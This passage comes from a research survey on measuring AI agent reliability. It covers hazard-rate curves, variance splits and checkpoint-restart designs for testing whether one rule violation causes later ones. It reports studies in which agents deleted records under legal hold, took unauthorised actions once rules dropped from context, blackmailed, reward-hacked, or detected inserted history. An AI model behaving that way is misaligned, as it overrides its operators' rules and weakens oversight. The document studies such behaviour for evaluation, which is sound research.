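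Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Human results did not fit a constant hazard. Humans succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts success at well under 1% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25% is an arithmetic error), but they succeeded at more than a fifth. Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce this result even if each person had a constant hazard, and warned in a footnote that pooling tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on the agents' results.

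In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, under which the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with t if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. With κ at 0.6, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. Ord concluded that agents' hazards fall as a task goes on.

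However, the curve compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, rather than following an agent through a single task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Half-life implied by the drop from the row above |
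|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 33 minutes |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 65 minutes |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 3.5 hours |

(The first row measures the drop from 100%.) Most successes on long tasks come from easy ones, so an analyst who saw only the column for all tasks might mistakenly think the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

### Why one curve can't settle the dispute

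Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how little a curve across tasks can reveal. In Zhao's model, the agent's probability of success on task i, which has length tᵢ, is

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ(tᵢ/s)ᵏ).

The frailty Zᵢ makes some tasks harder than others, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. If k is 2, for example, the hazard rises in proportion to the time spent. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with parameter κ can come from any k of at least κ, given a suitable distribution of frailty. A κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

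The same holds for METR's preferred curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Any k of at least β can produce this curve. A curve with β above 1 would show that the hazard rises within tasks, but no curve of either kind could show that the hazard falls, however much data METR collected.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs supply the missing information. If the hazard within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, because both require two hours without a failure. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both probabilities are 36%.

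In Zhao's model, two independent runs of task i both succeed with probability

pᵢ² = exp(−2Zᵢ(tᵢ/s)ᵏ).

Multiplying a task's length by 2^(1/k) doubles (tᵢ/s)ᵏ, so the average over tasks of length t is

P(both runs succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

When task length is plotted in doublings, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, half a doubling if the hazard rises in proportion to time spent, and more than one if it falls.

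The table shows the result for tasks at the agent's 50% horizon when β is 0.8. The single-run curve is the same in all three rows.

| Hazard within a task | k | Shift in doublings | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 1.25 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 0.5 | 43% |

The percentages are close together, so telling the cases apart takes many tasks.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

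Zhao applied this result to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. No model in either release had a 95% confidence interval for 1/k entirely above 1. The data therefore contain no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, though for many models they don't rule it out.

For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the evidence leans towards a rising hazard. In the first release, the five such models had estimates of 1/k from 0.24 to 0.43 (k between about 2.3 and 4.1), and all five intervals for 1/k were below 1. In the later release, the same comparison was possible for five models, and three had intervals below 1. The result also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but excluded tasks whose human times were expert estimates rather than measurements, none of the ten leading models in the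 later release had an interval below 1.

These estimates rest on several assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify.

- **Runs of the same task are independent.** If a faulty server makes several runs fail together, they agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, and k looks too high. The figures for the five models therefore compare only runs from different batches, separated by gaps of more than an hour. A fault that lasted for days could still distort them.
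- **The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.** The number of times METR ran each task must also not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
- **The single-run curve has the form that METR uses.** Zhao tried a more flexible curve, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful.

Errors in the human times threaten the main result less, because ordinary measurement noise inflates the estimate of 1/k and so makes a rising hazard harder to detect.

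A k above 1 still has two possible explanations. The hazard may rise as the agent works through a task, as it would if early errors caused later ones. Or tasks that take humans twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, even if its reliability doesn't change during the task. The first explanation assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which METR's data can't test because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

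*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives independent reason to doubt that human time tracks difficulty so neatly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would separate the two readings.

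Violation logs avoid this last problem because they record every step of each run. An analyst with several runs of each task can estimate how the hazard changes within a task without comparing short tasks with long ones. But she still has to account for differences between runs of the same task.

### What repeating a task leaves open

Repeating a run keeps the task and the prompt fixed, but not the interpretation the agent forms after the run begins. Suppose all 1,000 runs in the earlier example have the same task and prompt, and a fifth of the agents misread the rule by chance while planning. The pooled hazard still falls exactly as before.

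Comparing whole runs wouldn't reveal the problem. If a fifth of runs go wrong in every task, two runs of one task are no more alike than two runs of different tasks. The experimenter would find a correlation of zero between repeated runs and might conclude that all runs have the same risk.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early settling in question answering, where the errors are wrong answers rather than violations. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's activations across runs of the same question. Questions whose runs had more similar activations at the fourth step tended to have less variation in the length of the finished runs (a correlation of −0.35). There was no such link at the first two steps, which suggests that behavior settled after the agents had seen some evidence.

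Much of the link disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for how similar the retrieved text was across runs. Questions the model usually got right also looked much like those it consistently got wrong. Their method detects whether separate runs have converged by a given step, but it can't show when a single run adopted a mistaken interpretation or whether that run would have abandoned it.

### A nested experiment

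To find out where differences between runs arise, the experimenter can vary one level at a time. She might take 40 tasks and write three prompts for each. She runs every prompt five times, stops each run after the agent's first plan, and saves a checkpoint, which gives 600 plans. She then restarts the agent eight times from each checkpoint, for a total of 4,800 continuations, and records whether each one breaks the rule within its next eight opportunities.

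The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is the sum of four parts:

σ²(task) + σ²(wording) + σ²(plan) + σ²(later).

The last part covers everything that happens after the plan, including luck, new obstacles and any effect of the run's own violations.

She can estimate the parts from the bottom up. First she calculates the violation rate for each plan. These rates would differ by chance even if every plan were equally risky. At a true rate of 31%, for instance, rates based on eight restarts have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. For a plan with an observed rate of q over R restarts, the contribution of chance to the variance is about

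q(1 − q) / (R − 1).

She subtracts the average of this quantity from the observed variance among plans with the same prompt to estimate σ²(plan). Her estimate of σ²(wording) is the variance among a task's three prompt averages minus one fifth of the observed variance among plans, because each prompt average covers five plans. Her estimate of σ²(task) is the variance among task averages minus one third of the observed variance among prompts.

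In this example, 94% of bad starters and 15% of good starters violate at least once over eight opportunities, and the difference between the groups accounts for 47% of the total variance. That 47% would be variance between tasks if certain tasks cause bad starts, between wordings if certain prompts cause them, and between plans if agents misread the rule by chance while planning. Without restarts, we could not distinguish variance between plans from the effect of chance events later in the run.

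Some published evaluations already use part of this design. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to prompts, nests altered prompts within test items and splits the variance into item difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, nests repeated trials within scenarios. It also illustrates the general limit that variation at the lowest level can't be separated from the leftover noise unless the experimenter repeats that level too. The different prompts must also ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends keeping the task, content and answer format constant across wordings. Otherwise, a prompt that accidentally relaxes the rule would count as only a change of wording.

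Measurements of task performance suggest that the task often explains much of the variance in results, but far from all of it. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) and from 0.45 to 0.69 for four agents attempting scientific discovery in *Unsatz* (2026). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) instead compared agent configurations on a given task, and found that 39% of the variance in scores lay between configurations and the rest between runs of the same configuration. All these figures compare whole runs, so the variance between repeated runs combines differences in planning with luck later in the run.

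The split should be estimated separately for each model. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) restarted game-playing agents (not language models) several times from the same point. Differences between their first actions accounted for 3.1% of the variance in results for a strong agent and 40.5% for a weak one.

The checkpoint has to come early. Vasudevan and colleagues found that, in the patient-advocacy runs that reached their required outcomes, the median first breach of a permission rule came 42% of the way through. In 35% of these runs it came in the first third, so a checkpoint a third of the way in would often include a violation.

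A large task share doesn't prove that runs were risky from the first step. The travel agent described by Jiang and colleagues booked a forbidden flight only after ruling out the trains. Every run of that task would meet the same obstacle, so the resulting violations would count towards the task's share even though the agent started with a compliant plan.

### Change the starting instructions

Dividing the variance among its sources shows where differences lie, but to show that a starting condition causes violations, the experimenter must assign it, either at random or by running every task under every condition.

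Prompts alone can have large effects. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with system prompts that ranged from encouraging tool use to reinforcing safety. The share of safe tool calls rose from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Pooling runs with different system prompts would therefore make runs differ much more for GPT-5.2 than for Claude.

Two studies from November 2026 tested instructions to persist. In the first, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models three office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a documented rule, such as by deleting records under a legal hold. In one condition, the researchers added an instruction to see the task through and told the agent to keep going, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop before reaching the goal. Violations rose from 38.9% to 68.8% of runs in the three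 open models, and from zero to 27.1% in the commercial model.

This is strong evidence that the combined treatment causes violations, but only part of the treatment was a starting condition. The reminders went mainly to agents that had not yet broken the rule, because breaking it was the only way to reach the goal. An agent that stopped and reported the problem would have ended its run compliant in the other condition, but in this one it had to make the same decision up to six more times. Some of the increase may therefore come from extra opportunities to violate rather than a higher risk at each one.

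The larger study, *Unfinished-Bench*, helps separate the effect of the initial instruction to persist from that of the later reminders. Lee and colleagues found 439 pairs of matched runs in which the agent violated the rule only when told to persist. In half of these pairs, the violation came before any reminder, so the instructions present from the start were enough to produce it. The reminders therefore explain at most half of the added violations.

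The starting instructions may account for somewhat less than half of the real increase. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some pairs differ by chance. The published violation rates imply that about 85 pairs went the other way, with a violation only in the run without persistence. Chance should have produced at least a similar number of the 439. If all of those chance differences arose before a reminder, the starting instructions' share of the real increase would be closer to 40%. Running each condition several times would show how many of the differences were due to chance.

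### Take a rule away and put it back

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the problem Summer Yue suspected in the deleted-email case, where an agent's summary of a long transcript omits the rules. Five models worked on simulated tasks, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release, and always had a way to proceed within the rules. Partway through, the agent's software replaced the transcript with a summary that described the agent's progress but left out what it was forbidden to do.

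When an unauthorised action then became possible, agents took it in 62% of 250 runs across ten kinds of task. When Ying and colleagues repeated the tasks with the same urgency, tools and opportunities but kept the rules in view, the rate was zero. In four of the ten kinds of task, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs after a summary that omitted them and in none after a summary that kept them, so shortening the transcript was not in itself the problem. The 87% is probably higher than a typical rate, because the researchers chose four kinds of task in which violations had been common.

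In a separate experiment with six other kinds of task, agents that could see the rules still broke them in 9% of runs where they had the opportunity, compared with 55% for agents that could not see them. The loss of the rules was a change in conditions during the run rather than a difference at the start, but the experiment shows that such a change can cause violations without an earlier violation to trigger them.

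These experiments don't rule out a further effect of the violations themselves. The persistence and missing-rule studies score each run by whether it contains a violation, so they can't show what happens after the first violation.

Recording every step wouldn't be enough to fix this. If the starting instruction raises violations at step one, an increase at step two may not be an effect of having violated, because the instruction is still in the transcript and can raise the risk at step two directly.

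Suppose an instruction turns good starters into bad ones. If violations have no effect of their own, the risk at step two rises from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 percentage points. If a violation instead adds 10 points to a bad starter's risk at the next step and 30 points to a good starter's, the risk at step two rises from 2.6% to 33%, an increase of about 30 points. In either case, the experimenter could not tell from the increase alone how much of it the first violation had caused.

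## Randomise a violation in the middle of a run

To separate the effect of a first violation from the effect of whatever prompted it, an experimenter has to hold the run fixed up to that point and vary only the violation. She can do this by saving the transcript and world state as a checkpoint and restarting the run from it many times. The agent breaks the rule at the next step in some continuations and complies in others, and she compares what happens afterwards.

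Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for randomising violations. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs to see how often it could still complete the task. They also had language models read the runs and mark the first mistake in each. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested. These were task errors, not violations, but a judge reading about two violations in a row could just as easily mistake the first for the cause of the second.

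### The procedure

Suppose an agent that tidies files is about to reach one that it must not touch. The experiment has five stages.

1. Choose the opportunities by a rule that ignores everything that happened after them.
2. Save a checkpoint immediately before each one.
3. Create two or more versions, called arms, that differ in whether the agent violates the rule at that step.
4. Continue each arm many times with fresh random numbers and the same number of steps left, in a sandbox.
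5. Score the later violations without telling the judge which arm a continuation belongs to.

The first stage prevents the common mistake of using the original run as the control. Suppose the experimenter picks runs that contained five more violations after the first, restarts them without the first violation and sees only two. The drop may be luck, because she chose runs with unusually bad endings, and restarting them with nothing changed would usually produce fewer violations too. The control arm must therefore consist of new continuations.

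Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such a control to test whether one model can rescue another's failed office task by changing a single action. They restore the state before that action, substitute the new one and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They then do the same with the agent's own action and count only the difference in success between the two sets of runs.

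*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that comparing new continuations with the original run can be badly misleading. In a simulated four-step run, redrawing the first step, which had no influence on the outcome, appeared to change the result by 0.5, the same amount as redrawing the decisive second step. This happened because the simulation also redrew every later step in both cases. Comparing two sets of new continuations avoids the problem.

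For the last stage, the judge should see only the steps after the one that varies, plus any facts needed to apply the rule. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead showed the judge the earlier misconduct and told it to assess only the new response. Hiding the earlier step is safer, because in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, warnings did not stop judges from following earlier scores. The agent may still reveal the arm by writing that the last deletion worked, so a program should do the scoring wherever the rule allows.

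### Check that the restored run is the same run

A checkpoint must restore the agent's files, accounts and running software as well as its conversation. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a computer's files and programs. They repeated the recorded commands one at a time and compared the output and changed files with the original after each step. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the others because some commands printed different values each time. An experimenter who does the same should check whether the dropped runs had a different violation rate.

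They also tested whether continuations from the first step succeeded as often as ordinary runs. At some later checkpoints, they gave the agent its full allowance of steps again to measure how much of any drop in success came from having fewer steps left.

A restoration can be wrong even when the restored copies all behave identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed, and saving that position removed every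 difference.

If a snapshot omits part of a run's state, the omission does less damage to the comparison between arms, because both start from the same snapshot, but the result may describe slightly different runs from those in the logs. The experimenter should therefore compare restored runs with an uninterrupted one as well as with each other.

Some parts of a run are hard to save or control. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents should save their work, did not capture running processes or open tool sessions. The experimenters also could not control the model's random seed, so the difference between a single pair of continuations could change sign when they repeated the comparison. They therefore repeated unstable comparisons and kept all the results. Restoring a checkpoint took about ten seconds on average.

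### Let the model's own draw decide

The simplest way to vary the violation is to restart the agent repeatedly from the same point in the run, with the same transcript and world state, and let it act. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls this the null intervention because it changes nothing about the agent or its situation. The agent will violate the rule in some draws and comply in others. The task, the prompt, any early misreading and any obstacle are the same in both groups, so the groups differ only by chance.

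This shared starting point is what Lee's comparison of separate runs lacked.

The experimenter needs more draws when violations are rare. Collecting five violations takes about 17 draws if the agent violates with probability 0.30 at a checkpoint, and about 250 if the probability is 0.02. Each draw is only one step long, so she can take hundreds and continue only as many from each group as she needs.

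The method fails where the agent always makes the same choice. Mahale points out that redrawing such a step always gives an effect of zero, even if the choice does influence later steps, because there is no different choice to compare it with. For example, the portfolio manager that broke its position cap in all twenty periods after the target rose might never produce a compliant draw.

A more general limitation is that the agent usually reasons before it acts, so the violating and compliant draws differ in their reasoning as well as their commands. Suppose in a fifth of the draws from one checkpoint, the agent concludes that a lock no longer applies and then moves the file. This conclusion stays in the transcript and raises the risk of a later violation from 5% to 30%, whether or not the agent moves the file. Natural sampling would show an effect of 25 percentage points even though the forbidden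 command contributed nothing, because it measures the combined effect of deciding to break the rule and breaking it.

A second checkpoint between the reasoning and the command would isolate the command's effect. In practice, though, the reasoning often determines the command. If it ends with a decision to move the file, nearly every draw will move it. Many services also can't continue a half-written turn. Only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider that Wang and colleagues tested could do so.

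### Write the violation in or out

An experimenter can instead insert a violation into a compliant run, remove one that happened, or replace it with a compliant step. Editing the run works even where the agent would never violate, or never comply, and it can keep the reasoning the same in both arms. But it changes more than the violation, so it needs more controls.

| Arm | What the transcript contains | Purpose |
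|---|---|---|
| Violation | A forbidden action by the agent and its result | The treatment |
| Compliant step | A permitted action of the same length that the agent might have taken | Measures the effect of violating compared with complying |
| Neutral text | Text of the same length, in the same place, that says nothing about the task | Measures the effect of added length |
| Someone else's violation | The same forbidden action, attributed to another agent or a user | Separates having broken the rule from having seen it broken |
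| No edit | The original transcript | Measures the effect of editing itself |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list similar edits: repairing an error, attributing the same words to another source, adding neutral text of equal length and inserting an error. In the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, an arm that attributed the same cheat to another agent would have shown how much the effect depends on the agent having done the cheating itself.

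Neutral text can have effects of its own. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, matched a neutral note to an informative one in role, position, number of turns and length. On one benchmark, the neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's task success by about 7 percentage points.

Arms with the same step limit can still have different numbers of opportunities for a violation. In a different experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, the share of continuations that used all their steps ranged from 60% in one arm to 80% in another. Experimenters should count violations over a fixed number of opportunities and report how many continuations ended before reaching that number.

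Inserted text may also have less influence than text the model produces itself in the same run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. They added sentences to the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other runs. All three kinds had average effects close to zero.

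The researchers then sampled the model repeatedly at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had larger effects than the inserted ones, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Only 11% left the next part of the reasoning unaffected, compared with about a quarter of the inserted sentences. The sampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so their origin may not explain the whole difference. Still, an inserted violation with no effect is weak evidence that one the model produced itself would have none.

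The best text for the violation arm is therefore a violating step that the model itself produced from that checkpoint. If it never produces one, the experimenter has to borrow a step from elsewhere, and the estimate may be too low.

### Block some violations at random

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomise within live runs and need no checkpoints. Each time an agent reaches a suitable decision point, the software records the history so far and flips a coin to decide whether to intervene. In one experiment, the intervention was to have a reviewer check a customer-service agent's proposed action before it took effect.

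Whenever an agent attempts a forbidden action, the software could allow or block it at random. Agents in both groups have then decided to break the rule, so their reasoning is comparable, and nobody has to insert any history. The average effect applies only to runs that attempt a violation, since only those runs are randomised.

The drawback is that a blocked attempt differs from compliance, because the agent sees an error message that may deter it or prompt it to try another route. The experiment measures the effect of a successful violation compared with a failed one. This is useful to someone who plans to install a filter, but it is the p₁ − p₀ defined earlier only if blocking counts as complying.

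A run can also be randomised more than once, and the later outcomes can change the apparent effect of the first randomisation. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish an intervention's effect when later interventions remain random from its effect when no others follow. An experimenter interested in first violations can avoid this problem by randomising only the first attempt in each run.

### Vary the transcript and the world separately

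A checkpoint also lets the experimenter measure how much of a violation's effect comes from the transcript and how much from the world state. Suppose an agent grants itself administrator rights. The experimenter can restore the run in four versions, which differ in whether the transcript shows the violation and whether the account has the rights. The table gives invented rates of later violations.

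| | Account without the rights | Account with the rights |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript shows a compliant step | 10% | 14% |
| Transcript shows the violation | 16% | 26% |

The total effect is 16 percentage points, the difference between versions where the transcript and the world both reflect compliance (10%) and versions where both reflect the violation (26%). On their own, seeing the violation adds 6 points and having the rights adds 4. The remaining 6 points, called the *interaction*, arise only when the two occur together, perhaps because an agent that remembers gaining the rights is more likely to use them.

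Editing only the transcript would miss part of the effect. Removing the violation from the transcript but leaving the rights in place lowers the rate from 26% to 14%, a measured effect of 12 percentage points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that measuring the total effect requires branching the run from before the event, or changing both the transcript and the world.

In the two mixed versions, the transcript is false. An agent that remembers granting itself rights but doesn't have them will be unexpectedly refused when it tries to use them, and its reaction becomes part of the result. These versions are most useful for predicting what happens when someone cleans up only the transcript or only the world.

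Pakhomov and colleagues used this design to study task success in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after its first successful change to a database. The transcript reported either success or failure, and the database either contained the change or did not. They ran each of the four combinations twice with each of two models on 65 families of tasks, for 1,040 continuations. The effect of the reported result depended on the state of the database.

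The two reports differed in wording as well as truth, since only the failure report included an explicit statement that no data had changed. That statement may account for part of the interaction. In a violation experiment, the two versions of the transcript should describe the state of the world in equal detail.

### Weight checkpoints by the chance of a violation

The effect of a violation can differ between checkpoints, so the average depends on how much each one counts. To find the effect among runs that actually violate, the experimenter weights each checkpoint by its probability of a violation:

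average effect = Σ q_c τ_c / Σ q_c.

Here q_c is the probability that the agent violates at checkpoint c, estimated from the one-step draws, and τ_c is the effect at that checkpoint. A checkpoint where 30% of runs would violate contributes 15 times as many violating runs as one where 2% would, so it should get 15 times the weight.

In the earlier example with both run differences and a true effect, these weights give the 14-point average among the runs that violated, while equal weights give 26 points. A checkpoint where q is zero gets no weight, so it doesn't matter that natural sampling produces no violations there. Checkpoints where the agent always violates get the most weight but have no compliant draws, so they require editing.

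With natural sampling, the experimenter also has to compare arms within each checkpoint before averaging. If she instead pooled all the draws from the 200 bad and 800 good starters for whom violations had no effect, she would recreate the original 18-point repeat gap.

Taking checkpoints from just before violations in ordinary logs conveniently gives the right weights. Each checkpoint then enters the sample in proportion to its chance of a violation, so an equally weighted average of the effects is correct. This doesn't break the rule about choosing opportunities, as long as the selection doesn't depend on what happened after the violation and both arms consist of new continuations.

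Subtracting the weighted effect from the repeat gap gives the part due to differences between runs, including any obstacles already present at the checkpoint. Suppose the violation rate in the logs is 40% after a violation and 7% after a compliant step, a repeat gap of 33 points. If the experiment measures an effect of 10 points on the next step, run differences account for the other 23. If the margins of error are 4 points for the gap and 6 for the effect, and the errors are independent, the margin for the 23 points is about 7.

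The compliant continuations provide a check on this result. Weighted by q, their violation rate should be 30%, the rate the violating runs would have had if they had complied. Weighted by 1 − q, in a sample that represents all the opportunities, it should be 7%, as in the logs. A clear mismatch would suggest that restarting the runs changed the agent's behaviour.

### How many continuations to run

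Suppose 10% of continuations contain a later violation after a compliant step, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 20% after a violating step. If the continuations are independent, she needs about 199 per arm for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

Continuations from one checkpoint are not independent, because they share its level of risk. If each checkpoint supplies m continuations to a single arm, and their correlation is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

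1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five continuations per checkpoint and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and she needs about 358 per arm.

Using every checkpoint for both arms reduces this number, because a checkpoint's own level of risk then affects both sides of the comparison. If ρ′ is the correlation between continuations from the same checkpoint in different arms, the factor becomes approximately

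1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′.

| Design | Factor | Continuations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation per checkpoint, unpaired | 1 | 199 |
| Five per checkpoint, unpaired | 1.8 | 358 |
| Five per arm at each checkpoint, ρ′ = 0.1 | 1.3 | 259 |
| Five per arm at each checkpoint, ρ′ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 159 |

The last row applies when a violation has about the same effect at every checkpoint, and it requires only 32 checkpoints. If the effect varies, ρ′ is smaller and the experimenter needs more checkpoints. Adding checkpoints then helps more than adding continuations from the same checkpoints. With ρ′ = 0.1, raising the number of continuations per arm at each checkpoint from 5 to 20 would increase the total needed per arm from 259 to 557.

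Shen and colleagues ran 8 to 32 continuations from most points, and an average of 331 per failed run, to find where in each run success was lost. An experimenter who only wants an average effect can spread the same number of continuations over many more runs.

Uneven weights increase the required sample size. In the example with 200 bad and 800 good starters, weighting by q makes 1,000 checkpoints about as informative as 315 equally weighted ones. Taking checkpoints from just before logged violations avoids most of this loss of information. Detecting a 10-point interaction also takes roughly twice as many continuations in each of the four versions as detecting a 10-point difference between two of them.

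As with logs, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole tasks, or whole families of related tasks, as Pakhomov and colleagues did. Giving both arms the same random numbers might reduce the noise further, but Mahale shows that the two arms' choices become harder to match as their transcripts diverge.

### When a model recognises inserted history

The main threat to editing experiments is that the agent may recognise that it did not write the inserted step, and may then behave differently from an agent that really had broken the rule. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise inserted text "prefill awareness", since such text is commonly called a prefill.

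Researchers asked eight models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all of its previous text.

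Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never labelled its own text as inserted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and genuine text, was therefore 55–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models had recognition rates near zero. Under the most revealing form of questioning, Opus recognised 95% of inserted reasoning, so its lower figures are closer to a minimum than a maximum. Newer models have since replaced it and may do better or worse.

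In 32–40% of trials, Opus recognised an insertion or resisted it, but not both. Wang and colleagues define resisting as moving back towards the model's usual answer. When they inserted the start of an answer, Opus recognised the insertion but followed it anyway in 28% of trials. When they inserted an earlier turn, Opus returned to its usual answer without recognising the insertion in 28% of trials.

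Recognition and resistance also had different causes. Rewording by another model multiplied the odds that Opus would recognise the text by 4.7 but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. If an agent returns to compliance after an inserted violation, an experimenter therefore can't infer that it recognised the text, since it might also have done so after a violation of its own.

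Formatting can reveal an insertion even when the words are convincing. The testing software that Wang and colleagues used sometimes attached tags to messages when it reloaded them. The software's transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the model received them, and Opus cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags changed how often Opus attributed chat messages to itself or to others by 24 percentage points. The experimenter should inspect the raw text that the model receives in every arm. Natural sampling needs this check too, because it also reloads saved messages, although an artefact before the checkpoint would affect both arms.

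A model may notice an insertion without mentioning it. In a test with 14 models, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering when nobody asked about it, though some of the models could often identify inserted text when asked.

The experiment could underestimate a true effect if the agent recognises that a violation was inserted. Suppose a real violation raises the risk of a later one by 10 percentage points. If the agent recognises the inserted violation in 30% of continuations and ignores it, the measured effect falls to 7 points. If recognition also makes the agent more careful, so that its risk in those continuations drops 5 points below the baseline, the measured effect falls to 5.5 points.

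A model is less likely to recognise inserted text if the same model wrote it. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus five of its own ordinary responses to imitate while it wrote the insertions, its recognition rates in the three positions fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. The experimenter should use the same method to write the compliant step for the control arm. If later violations differ between runs with this compliant insertion and runs with an unedited transcript, either inserting text or the particular compliant step has an effect.

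A benign insertion can't remove the bias if the agent recognises inserted violations more easily than inserted compliant steps. The experimenter should therefore measure recognition separately in each arm. She should ask about it only after the last scored step, because warning Opus about inserted text beforehand raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points. She also needs unedited transcripts to measure how often the model disowns its own work. Wang and colleagues found that Opus disowned 88% of inserted transcripts of serious misconduct, but they had no genuine ones from which to estimate false alarms.

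The main estimate should include every continuation, and the recognition rates should be reported alongside it. Recognition happens after the treatment, so dropping the continuations in which the agent recognised the insertion can bias the estimate. If careful agents are more likely to notice an inserted violation, dropping their continuations would leave the violation arm with less careful agents and create an apparent effect.

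The experimenter can use natural sampling to estimate the remaining bias. At checkpoints where the agent sometimes violates without any edit, she can also insert a violating step, including its reasoning, that the same model wrote at another checkpoint. If natural violations raise the risk of later violations by 10 points and inserted ones by only 4, that is a reason to think her edits also understate the effect at checkpoints where natural sampling is impossible.

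## What experiments on agents' histories have found

Several research groups have changed an agent's history and measured what the agent did next. Most studied wrong answers or abandoned goals. The few that studied misconduct or broken rules either gave the agent a history of misconduct it had not committed or changed an earlier act that broke no rule.

### Wrong answers in a simple repeated task

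*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that is easy at every step. The model has a dictionary of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested answered without written reasoning. Most of them almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

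A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result, so that result doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise a single mistake would have made the later answers wrong by definition.

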